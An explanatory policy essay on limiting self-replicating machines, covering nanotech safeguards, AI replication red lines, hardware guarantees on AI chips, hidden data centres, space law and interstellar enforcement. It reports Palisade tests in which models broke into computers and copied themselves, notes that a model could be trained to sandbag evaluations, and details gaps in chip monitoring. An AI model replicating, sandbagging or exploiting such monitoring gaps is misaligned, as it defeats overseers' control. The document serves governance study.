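Nanotechnology researchers worked out most of these designs to rule out grey goo. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) describes a "vitamin architecture", in which a machine depends on a substance or fuel that it can't find in its surroundings, as people depend on vitamins that their bodies can't make. If each new machine needs one dose and the supplier ships 100 doses a month, the population can grow by at most 100 machines a month, however fast each one could copy itself. A thief who steals 10,000 doses can make only 10,000 more machines.

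In a "broadcast architecture", the owner keeps the building instructions (von Neumann's "tape") and sends them to the machine in encrypted form from a central transmitter. The machine stores none of them, so it stops building when the transmission stops. This could work for a factory on Earth or the Moon. At another star, signals from home would arrive years late, so the owner would need a local transmitter, which somebody else might capture.

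*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an example that combines the two designs. Tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. They receive their parts, power and control signals from outside, so a removed arm can't start a population elsewhere.

A designer could also cap the number of generations. Each machine would give its offspring a counter one lower than its own, and a machine with a counter at zero couldn't replicate. If every machine makes three copies, a cap of ten generations allows about 89,000 machines in all, starting from one machine. The designer would also need to limit how many copies each machine makes, because otherwise a single parent could produce a million offspring in one generation.

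Industry may not need free-living replicators, which find their own materials and copy themselves. Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that factories made of specialised tools could expand production rapidly without them. They wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Jacobstein agrees that such factories can be safe, and thinks the main risk is what people would make with them, such as large quantities of cheap weapons.

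Anyone who designs a replicator from scratch can leave these limits out, but some are easier to remove than others. Deleting a counter takes only a small software change. Replacing the broadcast takes a stolen copy of the instructions and enough memory to store it. Replacing an outside supplier may be much harder if the missing part is something like an advanced computer chip. Dependence on a part that is hard to make is therefore probably the most robust limit, as long as the supplier guards the means of making it.

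Jacobstein accepts that determined terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators able to spread in the natural environment. As a precedent for voluntary rules, he cites the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded researchers followed although they didn't have to. This gives some reason to expect that careful researchers would follow voluntary limits on replication, but it has little bearing on hostile ones.

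The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposes a treaty body called IntelRep with exclusive rights over self-replication. Member states would prosecute people who tried to break into self-replicating systems, and would screen customers for signs of misuse. IntelRep could act against builders in member states but would have no authority over anyone else.

### Prohibitions on AI replication

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

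This red line is hard to apply now because it prohibits the ability to replicate, not just the act. In Palisade's tests, models that anyone can download broke into other computers and installed working copies of themselves. A government could stop companies from releasing more such models, but it couldn't recall those that people already have. It could instead prohibit replication without permission, although someone would still have to detect the copies.

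Later appeals asked governments to make limits binding. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave self-replication without human authorisation as one example of what the agreement might prohibit. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. By early October 2026, governments had not agreed on a binding international ban on AI replication.

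Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a possible treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prohibit large-scale AI training but let companies keep running existing services. If inspectors couldn't verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The treaty is mainly meant to prevent the creation of more capable models, but the same controls would make it harder for a replicator to find computers.

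Existing law is much weaker than a limit on replication. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act mentions self-replicating models as a possible systemic risk. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, but it doesn't prohibit models that can replicate. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat self-replication alone as a reason for stricter safeguards.

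Regulators also have few ways to check what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers to report how much computing they use. The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but a model trained with fewer may also be able to copy itself.

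### What hardware guarantees could verify

States would want to check one another's data centres without revealing their own military or commercial secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read everything going in and out. The processor could certify, for example, that training a model had used less computation than an agreed limit, without revealing the exact amount. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret key used to sign these certificates, and could also destroy the AI chip.

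The same device could restrict copying by encrypting a model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. A stolen file would then be useless on any other computer.

The chips could also stop working unless they received a regular update, for example every three months. If the authorities withheld the update, a rogue AI on those chips would lose them within three months. The population from the earlier example, which doubles every 35 days, would grow about sixfold in that time. Petrie and colleagues propose an adjustable interval, which would have to be much shorter to contain a faster replicator.

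States might use the devices only to verify compliance, or also to enforce the rules. If the devices only verify, an owner can stop cooperating at any time, so other states must be ready to punish the owner. If they also enforce, the chips would block any use that broke rules several states had approved, even if the chips were stolen. But a country that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing new ones without the device.

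In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, such an agreement is stable under three conditions. Other states must detect cheating early enough that the cheat has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race that follows. Governments must believe that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. They must also not see victory as much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A government that values dominance far more highly might cheat even if it understood the danger.

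Even a thorough inspection could miss the theft of a single model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors might take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a cheat had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. But a thief may need to alter only one device to extract a model, and inspectors would have a one in 1,000 chance of catching it. Inspectors would have other safeguards, such as sending devices to customers at random. If a thief got past them all, the model could spread on chips that lack the device.

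Aarne and Petrie would also let states require evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities, including autonomous replication. But a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, which Petrie and colleagues consider a very difficult, unsolved problem. The device can't detect the purpose of a computation either. For example, a search for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or break in.

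### Chips outside the scheme

Hardware guarantees cover only chips that have the necessary device. Older chips lack it unless somebody adds it later, and Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could exempt consumer graphics cards. That exemption may be reasonable for an agreement about training the largest models, but a small replicating AI can run on one good graphics card.

A state could also hide a whole data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden facility would have to be for inspectors to have trouble finding it. It measures size in H100s, a widely used AI chip.

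| Size of facility | Power | What someone outside could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, because it fits inside a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. They estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may have no identifiable owner. If each of those ran one copy of a small model, a million copies could be running outside the scheme.

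The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s, but satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and electricity data for most of the range in between. A replicator needs only one suitable chip per copy, so it could operate far below the treaty's threshold.

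New chips are easier to control because very few companies can make them. Only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and three make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to an approved data centre. That would limit the growth of a hidden supply, even if inspectors never found all the chips already in it.

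Ansari rates 20 possible hardware controls and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. By one estimate, chips that measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a project that started now would need five and a half to eight years. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and small models will probably be more capable.

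Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can count something scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors measure declared stocks, seal containers and investigate any missing material. They can't shut down a reactor remotely, but they make it hard to divert material without leaving evidence. Ansari recommends this standard for AI chips, since no enclosure is likely to resist every attack by a state. Inspectors could similarly count chips, chip factories and rocket launches. But they couldn't count every copy of a file, and accounting for rock or sunlight would be pointless because a replicator can find both almost anywhere.

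### What space law requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law that applies to a replicating factory in space. Its members may not claim territory in space, place weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or build military bases on the Moon or other celestial bodies. Each state must authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space, and is responsible for those activities. It must also consult other states before an activity that might interfere harmfully with theirs. A state that let a company lose control of a factory on an asteroid would probably violate its duty to supervise.

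Members must also open their stations and equipment on celestial bodies to visitors from other member states, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. This is a useful start for inspections, but it doesn't clearly apply to a factory floating free in space. An owner could also use the notice period to move secret replicators.

The Outer Space Treaty does not limit self-replication and creates no inspectorate or penalties. It also lets states put lasers and other conventional weapons in orbit. A state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches and registers, but it is unclear who would have to register a factory that machines built on the Moon from lunar rock, since it was never launched. Lawyers also disagree about whether a company may own what it mines, given that no state may own the ground. Any member can leave the treaty with one year's notice.

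*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that states agree on rules for space before AI makes it possible to seize most of the resources there. Its suggestions include restricting the use of resources beyond Earth and requiring wide international approval for missions beyond the Solar System. Such rules are easiest to enforce while every spacecraft launches from Earth, where other states can watch the launch sites. Once factories on asteroids can build and launch probes, inspectors would have to watch the asteroids too.

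### Six requirements for governing a galaxy

Nobody has a working plan for enforcement among the stars. In the 2025 essay, JordanStone lists what a governing system would need in order to prevent galactic catastrophes:

1. It spreads ahead of civilisation, or at least along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
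4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations, and either work with them or extend itself into them.

JordanStone says that a system with this much knowledge and power would basically be God. The list is so demanding because it covers dangers such as vacuum decay, where a single failure would be irrecoverable. A system aimed only at replicators could make some mistakes if incumbents can destroy a rogue while it is small. For example, the system might miss a factory one year and still find it the next.

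The second requirement, that the system be impossible to sidestep, also conflicts with the need to correct the system if it goes wrong. JordanStone considers a back door that would permit a galactic catastrophe if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. But anyone able to use the back door could sidestep the system.

### Five ways to enforce a limit between the stars

In a 2026 essay, JordanStone compared several designs and warned that any plan made now is extremely likely to be very bad. The essay gives no response times, so those in the table are based on the distances and on who would have to act.

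| Design | Who detects a breach | Who acts, and how soon | If the enforcer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on resources with a stronger enforcer | The enforcer | The enforcer, within months if it has forces in the system, otherwise after years or centuries | Nobody else may legally own enough to restrain it |
| A coalition of equals | Neighbouring powers | Several neighbours together, usually after a decade or more | Other members can step in, unless too many defect together |
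| Monitors built into every settlement | The local monitor, perhaps before construction starts | Whoever has weapons nearby, within days or months in the same system | The settlement becomes a blind spot, though neighbours may notice that its reports have stopped |
| Identical AIs everywhere | The AI that runs each system | The same AI, almost at once | A shared flaw may leave no sound copy to help |
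| Expansion without independent actors | The machines at each outpost | The same machines at once, or the home system after years or millennia | The machines may become the independent actors that the design was meant to exclude |

**A cap with a stronger enforcer.** JordanStone would cap resources just below the smallest amount that could start a galactic catastrophe, whether that is one star system or a million. This might work for dangers that need enormous energy, but JordanStone assumes for this proposal that self-replicating spacecraft pose no threat. A rogue replicator starts far below any such cap, so the enforcer would also have to look for small factories. The cap would help later, once a replicator had used up its owner's allowance and had to break the rule to keep growing.

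The enforcer also has to decide where to keep its forces. Suppose every other power is limited to one star, and the enforcer owns 10,000. If it spreads its forces evenly over 1,000 regions, it is as strong in each region as ten ordinary powers, so eleven neighbours who joined forces could outmatch it there. If it keeps everything in one place, it could defeat any of them but might need thousands of years to arrive. JordanStone would have the enforcer oversee communications to prevent alliances against it, but worries that this would leave people little freedom.

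**A coalition of equals** could enforce the cap by jointly containing any power that exceeded it. JordanStone worries that a few civilisations could combine their resources to defy the cap. A lone defector is less of a problem, because its neighbours can outnumber it. If one civilisation in a million rejects the cap, and each decides independently, the chance that a defector's three nearest neighbours all reject it too is one in a billion billion. But civilisations that can talk to one another don't decide independently, and one persuasive ideology could win over a whole region.

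**Monitors in every settlement.** JordanStone quotes a suggestion by Jacob Watts for a system that watches only for dangerous activity, instantly deletes everything else it records, and alerts others but has little power of its own. It would be less intrusive than a powerful enforcer and could detect a project before anyone built the equipment. It would work poorly against a replicator started on an uninhabited comet, where there would be no monitors. As with other monitors at distant stars, an alert would help only if somebody in the same star system had weapons.

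**Identical AIs.** If copies of the same AI ran every star system, each could act on a local breach without waiting for a distant government. JordanStone proposes adding a central source of updates to tell the copies about new dangers or changes in moral theory. An update would reach the nearest copies within years but might take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so the copies would not stay identical. Anyone who captured the source could also send a harmful update to every system. Each copy could check updates before accepting them, but a flaw they all shared might affect every check.

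**Outposts without independent actors.** A civilisation could send machines to other stars to collect energy or do other useful work, while all independent powers stayed in the home system. People might also live in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. Both arrangements would reduce the number of actors who could start a catastrophe, but they depend heavily on every copy following its instructions, because the machines would have to build and maintain themselves light years from anyone who could correct them. If one outpost stopped following its instructions, no independent power would be nearby to contain it, and neighbouring machines might have the same fault.
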